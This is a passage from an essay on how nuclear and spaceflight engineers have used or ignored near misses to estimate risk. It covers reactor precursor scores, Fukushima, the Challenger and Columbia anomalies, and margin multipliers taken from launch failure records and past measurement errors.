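Minarick and Kukielka screened about 19,400 reports covering 1969 to 1979, examined 529 in detail and found 169 precursors, 52 of which they classed as significant. Human error contributed to about 38% of the significant ones. Minarick and Kukielka estimated 1.7 to 4.5 core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. Three Mile Island alone accounted for about half of that estimate, and two near misses accounted for most of the rest.

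In March 1975, an engineer at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was using a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the cables of two reactors. One of the reactors lost all its emergency core cooling systems. In March 1978, instruments at the Rancho Seco plant in California lost power and wrongly showed that a steam generator had enough water. The operators didn't act promptly, and the generator boiled dry. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission now estimates that the first event had a 40% chance of ending in core damage and the second a 30% chance.

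An industry review concluded that the estimate was 30 times too high, partly because the contractors hadn't given operators enough credit for improvising. But the reviewers had also added reactor-years up to 1982 without adding the precursors from those years, and had assumed that repairs after the worst events would work. After considering the criticism, the contractors lowered their range only slightly, to between 1.3 and 3.5 per 1,000, which was still 4 to 12 times the average from the published risk assessments.

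Minogue thought the precursor results and the assessments were "not inconsistent" if analysts left out Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco, since engineers had presumably fixed the causes. Leaving out these events is a reasonable way to forecast the following years, but a bad way to test the earlier assessments, because it excludes failures that could show they underestimated the risk.

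The NRC's list of significant precursors allows a rough check of the scores. It has 57 events from 1969 to 2002, leaving out Three Mile Island because it did end in core damage. Their scores add up to about 1.06. If the scores are right, events this serious should have produced about one American core-damage accident, and there has been one. The check is weak because two events account for two-thirds of the total, and because even if every score were ten times too high, there would still be about a 10% chance of at least one accident.

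The estimated accident rate fell from 23 per 10,000 reactor-years in the first period (Sattison's figure) to 1.6 per 10,000 in 1980–81. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), analysts examined 24 of 165 reports in 2024 and found nine precursors, and a tenth was found in an inspection. Six of the ten involved backup diesel generators or their equipment. The 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 are the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Two losses of outside power account for about 65% of the total risk from those 74.

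American reactors have probably become much safer, but it is hard to say by how much. Sattison warns against reading overall trends from the reports, because analysts have repeatedly changed the models and the rules for choosing events. The NRC thinks the early screening missed some precursors, while the early calculations may have exaggerated the risk of others. *The Accident Sequence Precursor Analysis* (Modarres, Martz and Kaminskiy, 1996) judged the programme useful but also called for more care in interpreting its results.

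### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

The near miss most like Three Mile Island happened 18 months before it, on 24 September 1977, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. A false signal closed a valve that supplied water to a steam generator, which removes heat from the reactor. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened nine times and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. Because of a misleading gauge reading, the operators thought the reactor had too much water, and they turned off emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. After about 20 minutes they noticed the open valve and blocked the leak. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, and the core was unharmed.

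The presidential commission on Three Mile Island later found that engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor, had realised that operators elsewhere could make the same mistake with much worse results. They wrote memos asking the company to send its customers new instructions, but it had still not done so on 28 March 1979, when one of its reactors at Three Mile Island lost its feedwater at nearly full power. The same kind of valve stuck open, and the operators cut back the emergency pumps. They took more than two hours to block the leak, and about half the core melted.

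George Low, who had managed the Apollo spacecraft project, described a very different system in the National Academy of Engineering's *Nuclear Power Reliability and Safety in Comparison to Other Major Technological Systems* (1980). He remembered midnight calls about failed tests at distant contractors. "No failure was too small to report" if it might affect the next flight. But Apollo had one customer and one spacecraft design, while the nuclear industry had many suppliers, designers and owners, and nobody was responsible for making sure that a lesson from a plant in Ohio reached a plant in Pennsylvania.

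The precursor programme gave somebody that job, but its scores alone might not have singled out Davis-Besse. The NRC scores the 1977 event there at 1 in 1,000, the minimum for a significant precursor, and 29 other American events before Three Mile Island score higher. An analyst who ranked them in 1978 would have looked first at Browns Ferry, Rancho Seco and many pump failures. Corcoran (2004) remarks in *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* that almost anyone can pick out the precursors of a famous accident afterwards.

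Reactor owners needed to know how a gauge had fooled the operators at Davis-Besse in 1977, which a score can't convey. The same kind of valve failed to close properly there in June 1985, after the plant had lost its feedwater again. The NRC scores that event at 1 in 100, ten times its score for the 1977 event. This time the operators blocked the leak, restored the water supply and used an emergency pump, presumably in part because the whole industry had learned about stuck valves from Three Mile Island.

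### Accident paths missing from the model

The main objection to the programme is that its scores come from a model, and the model may be incomplete. The true conditional probability has two parts:

P(core damage) = P(through listed paths) + P(through unlisted paths).

The model covers only listed paths, so the score in effect treats the contribution of unlisted paths as zero. Counting near misses can correct the estimate of how often a known pump fails, but it can't correct for a path missing from the model. A long series of low scores might therefore mean that reactors are safe, or that the model lacks the most dangerous paths.

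The models have lacked some important hazards. The NRC finished adding earthquakes to all of them only in December 2017, and high winds in 2020. In July 2024, 49 years after the fire at Browns Ferry, most still lacked internal fires, internal floods or both. For those plants, analysts use other studies, some from the mid-1990s, to judge roughly whether the missing hazard would push an event over the threshold.

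Some real events also didn't fit the models. From 1990 to 1992 analysts identified 84 precursors and set aside 149 other events as potentially significant but impractical to analyse, in some cases for lack of information. By 1997 the number set aside had fallen to zero. Better models may explain much of this fall, but changes in screening may also have contributed.

Supporters can reply that a plant can fail in a way analysts never imagined, and that the near miss can show them what to add to the model. Finding such failures was one of the programme's official aims. Minogue suggests that the event at Rancho Seco arguably revealed a new class of accident, in which a sudden flood of cold water puts dangerous stress on a hot, pressurised reactor vessel. The NRC began a programme of research on this kind of accident although no vessel had broken. Sattison concludes more generally that if analysts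 can't fit a noteworthy event into the model, the model may be inadequate.

This is a good reply, and it makes precursors more useful than a tally of accidents. But it works only if part of the unknown path to an accident happens first, somebody reports it, and a reviewer looking mainly for known kinds of trouble sees that it matters. It helps that reviewers can select any event that worries them, but most of the screening criteria come from failures already understood, so the NRC's finding that no new failure modes appeared in recent precursors is only mildly reassuring. Minogue himself thought it unreasonable to expect analysts to foresee every way that equipment could fail.

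Counting near misses is least useful for hazards that give no partial warning. Pumps and valves fail often enough to produce many small incidents for each large one. But an enormous tsunami may be both the first step in an accident and the rarest, so a plant could run for decades without any event that reveals the danger.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The backup generators started, but less than an hour later a tsunami overtopped the sea wall and flooded most of them and the electrical equipment they fed. Three reactors lost cooling and melted down. Downer says the plant's safety assessments relied on wrong assumptions about tsunamis and assumed that the backup generators would fail independently. The flood disabled most of them together, just as a single shared cause can disable duplicated aircraft systems.

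The NRC's programme covers only American plants, so it could not score events at Fukushima. A Japanese programme with similar models would probably have missed the danger. Each time a generator failed a test, analysts would have calculated the chance that the others would fail too, using the same false assumption that generators fail independently. The scores might have stayed low until the tsunami, so the objection seems correct on this point.

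A precursor of sorts had occurred in France in December 1999, when a storm flooded part of the Blayais nuclear plant and disabled some of its safety pumps. French engineers then strengthened the flood defences of their plants. Blayais showed that one flood could disable several safety systems at once, which is the kind of path to an accident that the programme's supporters expect near misses to reveal. But it was a river-estuary flood at a different type of reactor on the other side of the world, so plant owners in Japan could easily treat it as irrelevant.

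Fukushima's owner, TEPCO, also had a warning that didn't depend on any near miss. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, while the plant was prepared for only about 6 metres. Like the American insurers before Hurricane Andrew, TEPCO didn't act on its better estimate. It asked for further study and had not raised its defences by 2011.

The clearest near miss happened on the same afternoon as the accident it could have helped prevent. The tsunami that led to the meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi also struck Fukushima Daini, a sister plant about 12 kilometres away, and knocked out much of its cooling. Daini kept one outside power line, and workers laid several kilometres of emergency cable by hand and saved all four reactors. If the wave had struck only Daini, engineers could have learned nearly everything they needed to know about flooding without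 a meltdown.

After Fukushima, the US National Academy of Sciences pointed out in a report that all three famous accidents had started with events that the plants were not designed to withstand. It recommended fuller use of risk assessment in regulation, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That would probably have helped at Fukushima, where the tsunami was foreseeable, but risk assessment helps only with the paths to an accident that somebody thinks to include.

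Downer would rather have regulators study the consequences of a meltdown, however unlikely it seems. They might then plan larger evacuations and reconsider putting several reactors on one site, where a failure in one can endanger the rest. At the time of the Fukushima accident, the NRC's fallout models extended only 50 miles. These precautions would reduce the harm from a meltdown whatever caused it, so they are more like a margin for unknown hazards than adding another branch to the model would be.

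American plants have since added a margin of this kind by buying portable pumps and generators that crews can connect if the fixed ones fail. The crews don't need to know in advance whether a flood, a fire or something nobody has listed will disable the fixed equipment, but they do need to reach the reactor in time.

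## The Space Shuttle, whose near misses were taken as proof of safety

American reactor analysts study near misses because reactor accidents are so rare. NASA had many near misses on the Space Shuttle, but its managers mostly took them as evidence that the Shuttle was safe. The Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and two of those flights killed all seven people aboard. Challenger broke up during launch in January 1986 after hot gas leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Columbia broke up on its way home in February 2003 because a piece of insulating foam had punctured its wing during launch. Joint leaks and foam strikes had both occurred on earlier flights that landed safely.

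### O-ring erosion before Challenger

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, and putty in front of them was meant to keep hot gas away. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, expected the gas to touch the rings, so the acceptable amount of erosion was zero.

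A 1977 test showed that pressure, which was supposed to close the joint, opened it instead. An engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center called leaving the design alone "unacceptable", but Thiokol doubted that the opening would cause serious trouble, and the basic design stayed. The second Shuttle flight, in November 1981, came back with a ring eroded to a depth of 0.053 inches. Nobody raised the erosion at the review before the next flight.

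After more erosion in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that the damage could go no deeper than 0.090 inches. A laboratory test had shown that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. Managers accepted this margin of about 5% and approved the next flight.

One of the safety checks made the erosion worse. Technicians pumped air into each joint to test for leaks, and the air could blow holes in the putty that later let hot gas through. When they raised the test pressure in the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56%. At 200 pounds it reached 88%. NASA and Thiokol knew about this side effect but wanted to be sure the joints passed the test.

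In April 1985 a ring in a nozzle joint failed to seal and eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum. The second ring eroded too, but it held. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, then imposed a launch constraint, which was supposed to apply until engineers fixed the problem or showed that it would not recur. He waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's last. He argued that the calculated maximum applied only to rings that sealed, and that the stronger leak test would catch any that didn't. In July Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, warned his company that the same failure in a joint between booster segments could kill a crew.

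Cold was a further danger. In Thiokol's bench tests, a squeezed ring kept contact with the metal at 100°F and lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F. At 50°F it still had not regained contact after ten minutes. On the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest flight so far, but the company's managers overruled them.

Challenger launched with a joint at about 31°F. The managers had compared temperatures only for the earlier flights with damaged rings, which showed no clear pattern. Including the undamaged flights reveals one. All 4 earlier flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with 3 of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest of these flights would all be among the seven damaged ones about 1 time in 300.

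### Foam strikes before Columbia

Foam on the Shuttle's external tank kept the liquid hydrogen and oxygen inside cold. NASA's design rules forbade the tank from shedding debris, because parts of the orbiter's heat shield were so easily damaged that a thumbnail could mark them. But debris hit Columbia on the very first flight, and technicians had to replace more than 300 tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) later found foam loss on 65 of the 79 flights for which it had pictures.

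Some of the largest pieces of foam came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge, shaped by hand, where the tank joined the orbiter. When a piece measuring 19 by 12 inches came off in 1983, NASA repaired the heat shield and closed the case without correcting the cause. After another loss in 1992, one office called the damage an "accepted flight risk", while another decided that the foam was not a safety issue. Staff came to see foam strikes as a familiar, understood problem that mainly meant repairs between flights. During the Challenger inquiry, the Shuttle programme's manager had cited NASA's handling of foam as evidence that it managed risk well.

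In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's last, a piece of the ramp hit part of a booster. NASA's photo analysts wanted to class the loss as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required NASA to solve the problem or show it was harmless before the next launch. Managers, who were under pressure to finish a section of the International Space Station on time, only asked the tank's engineers to find the cause. The deadline for finding it slipped until after Columbia's planned return. When foam hit Columbia in January 2003, worried engineers lost the argument to managers who believed foam could not hurt the orbiter.

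NASA knew of four earlier losses of foam from the ramp. Even if each had a 50% chance of destroying the orbiter, the Shuttle would have had a 6% chance of surviving all four, so the safe landings were very weak evidence that such losses were harmless. The Shuttle's hundred or so other flights added little evidence, since on most of them no piece of that size is known to have come off.

The record of near misses was also incomplete. NASA had pictures of two more losses from the ramp but didn't notice them until the board asked for a review. Only 72 of the 113 flights had usable pictures of the ramp. If losses were as common on the other 41, there were about four more that nobody saw.

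### Normalization of deviance

In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the pattern in the O-ring decisions "normalization of deviance". Engineers see something the design does not allow, analyse it, find a reason to think it is tolerable, and fly again. When the flight returns safely, they come to see the deviation as normal and judge the next one against it instead of against the original design. Thiokol and NASA at first accepted no erosion, then 0.053 inches, then a calculated 0.090 inches, and no single step looked reckless to the people taking it.

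Vaughan thought that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules and had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. The Rogers Commission was harsher. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarises the commission as finding that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew or should have known that the joints were dangerous, and failed to tell senior officials or act promptly.

The two accounts suggest different remedies. If bad managers caused the accident, NASA could replace them, but if ordinary procedure caused it, their replacements would probably do the same. The Columbia accident supports Vaughan's account, because 17 years later NASA had accepted a different hazard in much the same way. But the Rogers Commission was right that some warnings never went far enough up. It found that the people who decided to launch Challenger did not know the recent history of the O-rings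 or that Thiokol's engineers still objected.

### Why surviving an anomaly does not show a margin

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman attacked the reasoning. On one flight, a ring had eroded to a depth of one-third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring failed only when the cut was a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beams are not supposed to crack. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

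A safety factor of three is informative when engineers know roughly what load to expect. Nobody knew what determined the depth of the erosion, which varied between flights and between joints. Thiokol predicted the depth using a curve drawn through scattered data, and some points lay at twice the curve's value. Erosion twice as deep as predicted would therefore have been unsurprising, even if the formula had no other faults.

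Surviving an anomaly is still slightly good news, so it isn't absurd to take some comfort from it. The trouble is that the anomaly itself is much worse news. Suppose engineers are 99% sure that a joint is sound. A sound joint would erode on 1 flight in 1,000, while a flawed one would erode on 1 flight in 4, and a tenth of those erosions would destroy the Shuttle. Then a flight lands safely with an eroded ring. The chances of seeing this are

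sound: 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099

flawed: 0.01 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.00225.

The probability that the joint is flawed is now 0.00225/0.00324, or 69%. But if the engineers record only that the flight landed safely, the probability falls from 1% to 0.98%. A rule that raises the margin after each failure and lowers it after each success would lower it after this flight, because the flight would count as a success.

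### Estimates of the risk to a crew

Feynman found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one. NASA's range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a reasonable estimate for mature designs, and that special care might reduce the rate to a little below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no crew and that a crewed vehicle's chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

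Analysts also made formal estimates of the risk of losing a Shuttle. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, collects these estimates. The last column below shows how many losses to expect if each estimate had been right for all 135 flights, compared with the two that occurred.

| Year | Main basis | Chance of losing a crew, per flight | Losses expected in 135 flights |
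|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Engineering judgement | 1/1,000 to 1/10,000 | 0.01 to 0.14 |
| 1983 | More use of failure data | about 1/35 | 3.9 |
| 1995 | Limited risk assessment | 1/131 | 1.0 |
| 1998 | Similar, without integrating the Shuttle's elements | 1/234 | 0.6 |
| 2003–2010 | Full risk assessments after Columbia | 1/61 to 1/90 | 1.5 to 2.2 |

The table is only a rough test, because the Shuttle changed over 30 years and two losses are compatible with several of the estimates. But the record fits the 1982 range very badly. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, explain that NASA required its early analysts to use the opinions of its own experts, who put the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000 per flight. They also cite a later analysis showing that the near misses before Challenger could have revealed a much higher risk. The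 precursor scores for reactors use near misses to estimate risk in the same way.

Two years before the Columbia accident, Paté-Cornell and Dillon came close to describing it. They wrote that analysts had to study the Shuttle as a whole, and gave the example of insulation coming off the tank and damaging the heat shield. Different NASA centres managed the tank and the heat-shield tiles. A study in the early 1990s had attributed about 10% of the total risk to the tiles under the orbiter, although the insulating foam that destroyed Columbia hit the front edge of the wing rather than these tiles.

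### Reconstructing the risk in hindsight

Near the end of the programme, *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used NASA's latest risk model to estimate how dangerous the earlier flights had been. The model reflected what NASA had learned from 30 years of flying, including from both accidents. Hamlin adjusted it to match the Shuttle's design at important points in its history and recalculated the risk at each.

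Benjamin and colleagues report that the reconstruction gave the first flight a 1 in 12 chance of losing its crew. A press report on collectSPACE gives slightly higher risks, 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, which ended with Challenger's last flight. At 1 in 12 per flight, NASA should have expected to lose about two crews in its first 25 flights. It lost one. The chance of losing one or none was 37%, so the reconstruction is compatible with the record.

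Benjamin and colleagues then estimated what a detailed assessment would have found at the time. They took Hamlin's calculation and used much lower probabilities for booster failure and debris during launch, the two paths the accidents had exposed, as if neither accident had occurred. Just before Challenger's last flight, the total risk was about five times this lower estimate. If the true risk was 1 in 10, even a careful assessment would have put it at about 1 in 50.

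The managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 was therefore about 2,000 times lower than the risk that a good assessment could have found, and that risk was itself five times too low. The first error, by far the larger, came from ignoring evidence that NASA already had. The second came from greatly underestimating how likely known hazards were to kill a crew, rather than from hazards that nobody had imagined. NASA knew before the accidents that cold could make O-rings fail and that foam could damage the orbiter. This does not establish how large a margin NASA should add to new assessments for such errors.

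The reconstruction also shows that the risk fell in steps, mainly after the accidents. Hamlin found little improvement over the first 25 flights, although O-rings were eroding and foam was falling throughout. The risk then fell by about 40% with the redesign after Challenger and by about 35% with the changes after Columbia. The near misses had provided much of the information NASA needed, but it mostly waited for a disaster before acting.

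NASA also raised the risk unintentionally. In the late 1990s, it stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam because of a federal directive. Far more debris then hit the orbiter, and the estimated risk of losing a crew rose by about 80%. The correction after Challenger did not prevent this because it concerned a different part of the Shuttle. The new process can't fully explain the ramp's failures, though, because five of the seven known foam losses there happened before the change.

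All of these figures depend on hindsight. The analysts knew which two paths had killed crews and gave them high probabilities partly for that reason. If Columbia was unlucky, the model may overstate the danger from foam on earlier flights. If some other path was just as dangerous but never caused an accident, the model may still leave it out, in which case the factor of five is too low. Two accidents are too few to show which error is larger.

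### Experiments on how people read near misses

In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested whether people outside the Shuttle programme make the same mistake. In one study, students and NASA staff and contractors rated the manager of a space mission that had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. The manager made the same decisions in each case, so any difference in the ratings came from the outcome. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one whose mission had failed.

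In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley had people operate a simulated Mars rover and choose between a safer and a riskier course in bad weather. Everyone saw the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group tended to take more risk. Dillon and Tinsley argue that near misses make people feel safer even if the odds they calculate stay the same.

The rover's survival through a few storms is only weak evidence that the failure data were too pessimistic, so it does little to justify a participant's riskier choice. A better reason for caution about these results is that participants had no real rover to lose and no colleagues who might object. But NASA had real shuttles to lose and people who might object, and it still accepted the erosion and the foam.

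Near misses can also make people more cautious. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) studied decisions about hurricanes and deepwater drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen took more risk afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The facts people notice can therefore matter as much as the event. Someone who remembers that the house survived the last hurricane is encouraged to stay at home, but remembering that a tree missed the bedroom by a yard might persuade them to leave.

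### When a near miss raises a margin

A near miss is much more likely to raise a margin if engineers have fixed a standard beforehand and keep to it. The Army raised its strength requirement for fighters after James Doolittle's 1924 test flight came close to a design limit that it had set in advance. NASA instead compared each eroded O-ring with a limit that it had worked out after the erosion began, and flew again with a calculated margin of only about 5%.

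The burden of proof also matters. Under NASA's own rules, an unexplained anomaly was supposed to hold up the next launch. But managers could waive the rule, move the deadline or call the problem familiar, and engineers then had to show that the next flight would be dangerous. They rarely could, because there was too little data on cold joints or large pieces of foam to show that a flight would be either dangerous or safe.

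Even a disaster may not change these habits outside the part that failed. NASA cut its safety staff after the Shuttle's first test flights went well. It corrected many such mistakes after Challenger, but the National Academies' *The Silent Safety Program Revisited* found that it was repeating many of them with the Shuttle's software. A contractor had listed 38 potentially dangerous software behaviours in 1979, and the developers apparently no longer knew the list existed. *Recurring Causes of Human Spaceflight Mishaps during Flight Tests and Early Operations* (Barth, Lilley and colleagues, 2020) examined eight mishaps from several programmes and found that failure to learn from earlier incidents was among the nine most common problems.

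One of those eight was a near miss that NASA did act on. On the Shuttle's first flight, the pressure wave from booster ignition hit the orbiter much harder than engineers had predicted. Before the second flight, NASA added water to the launch pad to dampen the wave. It probably helped that engineers had measured the excess directly and could fix it at the launch pad, without redesigning the boosters or grounding the Shuttle for years.

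## New rockets and old forecasts, and margins borrowed from other records of error

After 30 years of Shuttle flights, analysts could estimate that the early ones had been about five times as dangerous as a careful assessment would have found. Engineers with a new rocket need such a figure before the first launch, when the rocket has no record of its own. They can try to borrow one from earlier rockets. If those turned out to be several times riskier than anyone could have calculated, the new one may be too.

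Benjamin and colleagues worked out a margin of this kind for NASA. The agency routinely made its contractors hold reserves of money, time and mass, but it required no margin between the calculated chance of losing a crew and the highest chance it would accept. Omitting this margin amounts to assuming that unknown hazards add almost nothing to the risk. NASA's safety advisers warned in their 2014 report that the actual risk of its next rocket could be significantly higher than calculated.

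### How launch failures become a multiplier

Between 1957 and 1999, 390 of the world's 4,378 space launches failed, or about 9%. New rockets failed more often. Benjamin and colleagues compared 19 launch systems, 15 of which had flown at least five times. Across each of those 15 systems' first five launches, 21 of 75 failed, or 28%. That is about four times the 7% failure rate over all launches of the 19 systems.

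Unknown hazards don't account for all of that difference, because engineers also got better at controlling the hazards they already knew about. To separate the two, Benjamin and colleagues fitted curves to the failure records. For the Soviet Soyuz and Molniya rockets, the chance of failure on flight n was roughly

all risks: 0.72 × e^(−0.018n)

known risks: 0.073 × e^(−0.0009n).

On the first curve, which covers the early flights, the risk halves about every 40 flights, because engineers removed the cause of each failure once they found it. On the second, it halves only about every 770 flights. At the start, the total risk was about ten times the known risk (0.72/0.073). The curves meet after about 134 flights, when most of the unknown hazards are gone.

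The same method gave a ratio of about 3 for the American Atlas rocket and about 1 for Delta. Delta's designers started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Thor had failed 5 times in its first 10 launches. Most of these programmes had no risk assessment, so the "known" part is also estimated from the failure record.

To use such a ratio, an engineer multiplies the calculated risk:

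total risk = calculated risk × (1 + M).

M is the unknown or underappreciated risk divided by the known, calculated risk. An M of 3 makes the total risk 4 times the calculated risk, so a calculated 1 in 1,000 becomes 1 in 250. Benjamin and colleagues call an M of 4 typical for complex systems with little or no operating experience. That makes the total 5 times the calculated risk, or 1 in 200 in the same example.

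NASA can also work backwards from the risk it will accept. For a 210-day flight to the International Space Station on a commercial spacecraft, the limit is a 1 in 200 chance of losing the crew, according to *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?* With an M of 4, a new spacecraft would meet that limit only if its calculated risk were 1 in 1,000 or lower.

### Which projects need a larger margin

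Benjamin and colleagues adapted their recommended values from the safety handbook of NASA (2014).

| M | A calculated 1/1,000 becomes | Kind of project | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/1,000 | At least 125 flights of the same or an equivalent system, and a risk that has levelled off | Four launch systems after 125 flights |
| About 1 | 1/500 | Little time pressure, safety ahead of cost, no significantly new technology | Delta |
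| About 2 | 1/333 | Moderate time pressure with cost at least equal to safety, or heavy pressure and new technology with safety first | Atlas, and the Shuttle with its later improvements |
| About 4 | 1/200 | Heavy time pressure, new technology, cost or schedule at least equal to safety | The Shuttle |
| Up to 9 | 1/100 | Extreme time pressure, safety clearly second, technology well beyond existing knowledge | Soyuz and Molniya |

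Features of both the design and the organisation raise M. A complicated system can fail through interactions between parts that nobody thought were connected, and a scaled-up design can go beyond what its builders understand, as the longest bridges did. In the organisation, managers may not hear bad news from below, or several contractors may share the work without proper oversight. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one organisation used metric units and another used imperial ones.

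Benjamin and colleagues put particular weight on schedule pressure. In one method for estimating human error, a constant shortage of time makes people five times as likely to make mistakes.

NASA's planned return to the Moon's surface would need one of the larger margins on this scale. According to *NASA Safety Panel Warns of “High Risk” for Artemis III*, the agency's safety panel has objected to a "stacking of firsts" on Artemis III and worried that schedule pressure could override safety work.

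### How solid the multiplier is

The table summarizes experience reasonably well, but it looks more precise than it is. For example, it gives Delta an M of about 1, although the paper's own analysis found that Delta's total and known risks were about equal, which would make M about 0. Rounding up may be sensible caution, but it is a judgement rather than a result of the analysis.

The fourfold difference between early and long-run failure rates also depends on weighting every launch equally. Soyuz and Molniya accounted for 1,573 of the 3,665 launches in the long-run figure but only 5 of the 75 early ones. If each of the 15 systems is weighted equally instead, the long-run rate rises to 12% and the ratio falls from 4 to 2.3. Part of the change comes from two systems that had launched no more than 12 times each.

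The paper's other evidence suggests similar ratios but is weak. Benjamin and colleagues calculate that core-melt accidents have been four times as frequent as the Reactor Safety Study predicted, but that ratio is based on only three accidents, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 12. They also cite hydraulic and mechanical devices whose early failure rate was up to 12 times the mature rate. They halved this to 6 because they assumed that better technology had contributed a factor of 2, as they thought it had for the Shuttle.

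A deeper problem is that the method multiplies the calculated risk instead of adding a fixed amount to it. Suppose a spacecraft has a calculated risk of 1 in 1,000 and an M of 4, for a total of 1 in 200. Engineers then improve one known weak part and cut the calculated risk to 1 in 10,000. The formula now gives a total of 1 in 2,000. But if the improvement did nothing about unknown hazards, those hazards still contribute 4 in 1,000, and the total is about 1 in 244.

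Benjamin and colleagues reply that safety improvements usually protect against more than the hazard that prompted them. After the Columbia accident, NASA began scanning the Shuttle in orbit for foam damage, and the scans could also reveal damage from tiny meteoroids. Benjamin and colleagues concede that a narrow fix would not provide this wider protection. A manager who wanted to meet a limit cheaply would have good reason to choose narrow fixes, since each one also shrinks the official allowance for everything else.

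The multiplier also can't correct a bad calculation. Benjamin and colleagues intend it only for a full risk assessment whose results agree with those of similar systems that have long been in service. Even the largest multiplier in the table would have raised the Shuttle managers' risk estimate from 1 in 100,000 to only 1 in 10,000, still about 1,000 times too low for the early flights.

NASA's cost overruns are another reason for caution about how well people use such records. By the paper's rough figures, Apollo, the Shuttle, the Hubble telescope and the James Webb telescope cost between 3 and 4.6 times their original estimates. Overruns are frequent, visible and survivable, so they should be ideal for learning from failure. But researchers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory studied 34 missions and found that estimates of the necessary reserves had not improved in 20 years. NASA had the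 information, but its "can-do" culture and unstable funding presumably made it hard to act on.

### Shlyakhter's record of past errors

Rocket failures are one source for a borrowed margin. Alexander Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, used errors that had mostly hurt nobody, such as those in scientific measurements. Scientists usually publish a measurement with a standard deviation, which indicates how far off it is likely to be. If errors follow a bell curve and the scientists have judged their uncertainty correctly, the true value lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the measurement 95% of the time. Shlyakhter wanted to know how often this happened in practice.

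He collected old measurements of particles and atomic nuclei and compared each with a recent measurement at least four times as precise, which he treated as the true value. In 1961, for example, the recommended mass of the electron was 0.510976 MeV, with a standard deviation of 0.000007. The 1990 value was 0.51099906, so the old one was wrong by 3.3 of its own standard deviations. An error that large should happen only about once in 1,000 measurements.

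Across 340 such pairs in three data sets, errors exceeded two standard deviations 15% to 30% of the time, compared with the 5% or so that a bell curve predicts. They exceeded four standard deviations about 5% of the time, roughly 700 times as often as predicted.

Shlyakhter found a pattern of errors similar to the nuclear physicists' at a former uranium plant in Fernald, Ohio, where lawyers had about 200 soil measurements repeated for a court case. *Statistics of Past Errors as a Source of Safety Factors* attributes the errors partly to the original analysts overlooking how much of the uranium their chemical process actually extracted.

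Forecasts were worse. Shlyakhter compared United Nations population projections from the early 1970s with countries' actual populations in 1985. *Quantifying the credibility of energy projections from trends in past data* (Shlyakhter, Kammen and colleagues, 1994) describes how he and his colleagues also checked official American energy projections for 1990, which gave low, middle and high figures. Shlyakhter assumed that the forecasters thought the truth had a 68% chance of falling between the low and high figures, which makes half the range equal to one standard deviation.

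That assumption may be unfair to the energy analysts. Sherwin (2018) points out that the energy projections describe what should happen under existing policies without major technological breakthroughs, and are explicitly not intended as forecasts. Still, people used them as forecasts, and anyone who relied on the published range would have faced the errors that Shlyakhter counted.

### Widening a 95% range

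Shlyakhter described all these errors with a single number, u. Let t be the true standard deviation divided by the stated one. Experts are mostly overconfident, so he assumed that t is never below 1 and that larger values become less likely along half of a bell curve:

f(t) = (1/u) × √(2/π) × exp(−(t − 1)² / (2u²)), for t ≥ 1.

A larger u means that experts more often understate their uncertainty by a lot. For any particular t, the error itself follows an ordinary bell curve that is t times as wide as stated. Averaging over all values of t gives the chance of an error larger than x stated standard deviations:

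S(x) = ∫₁^∞ f(t) × 2[1 − Φ(x/t)] dt,

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. When u is 0, this is the ordinary bell curve. When u is at least 1 and x at least 3, it is close to

S(x) ≈ e^(−x/(0.7u + 0.6)).

For a 95% range, S(x) has to equal 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

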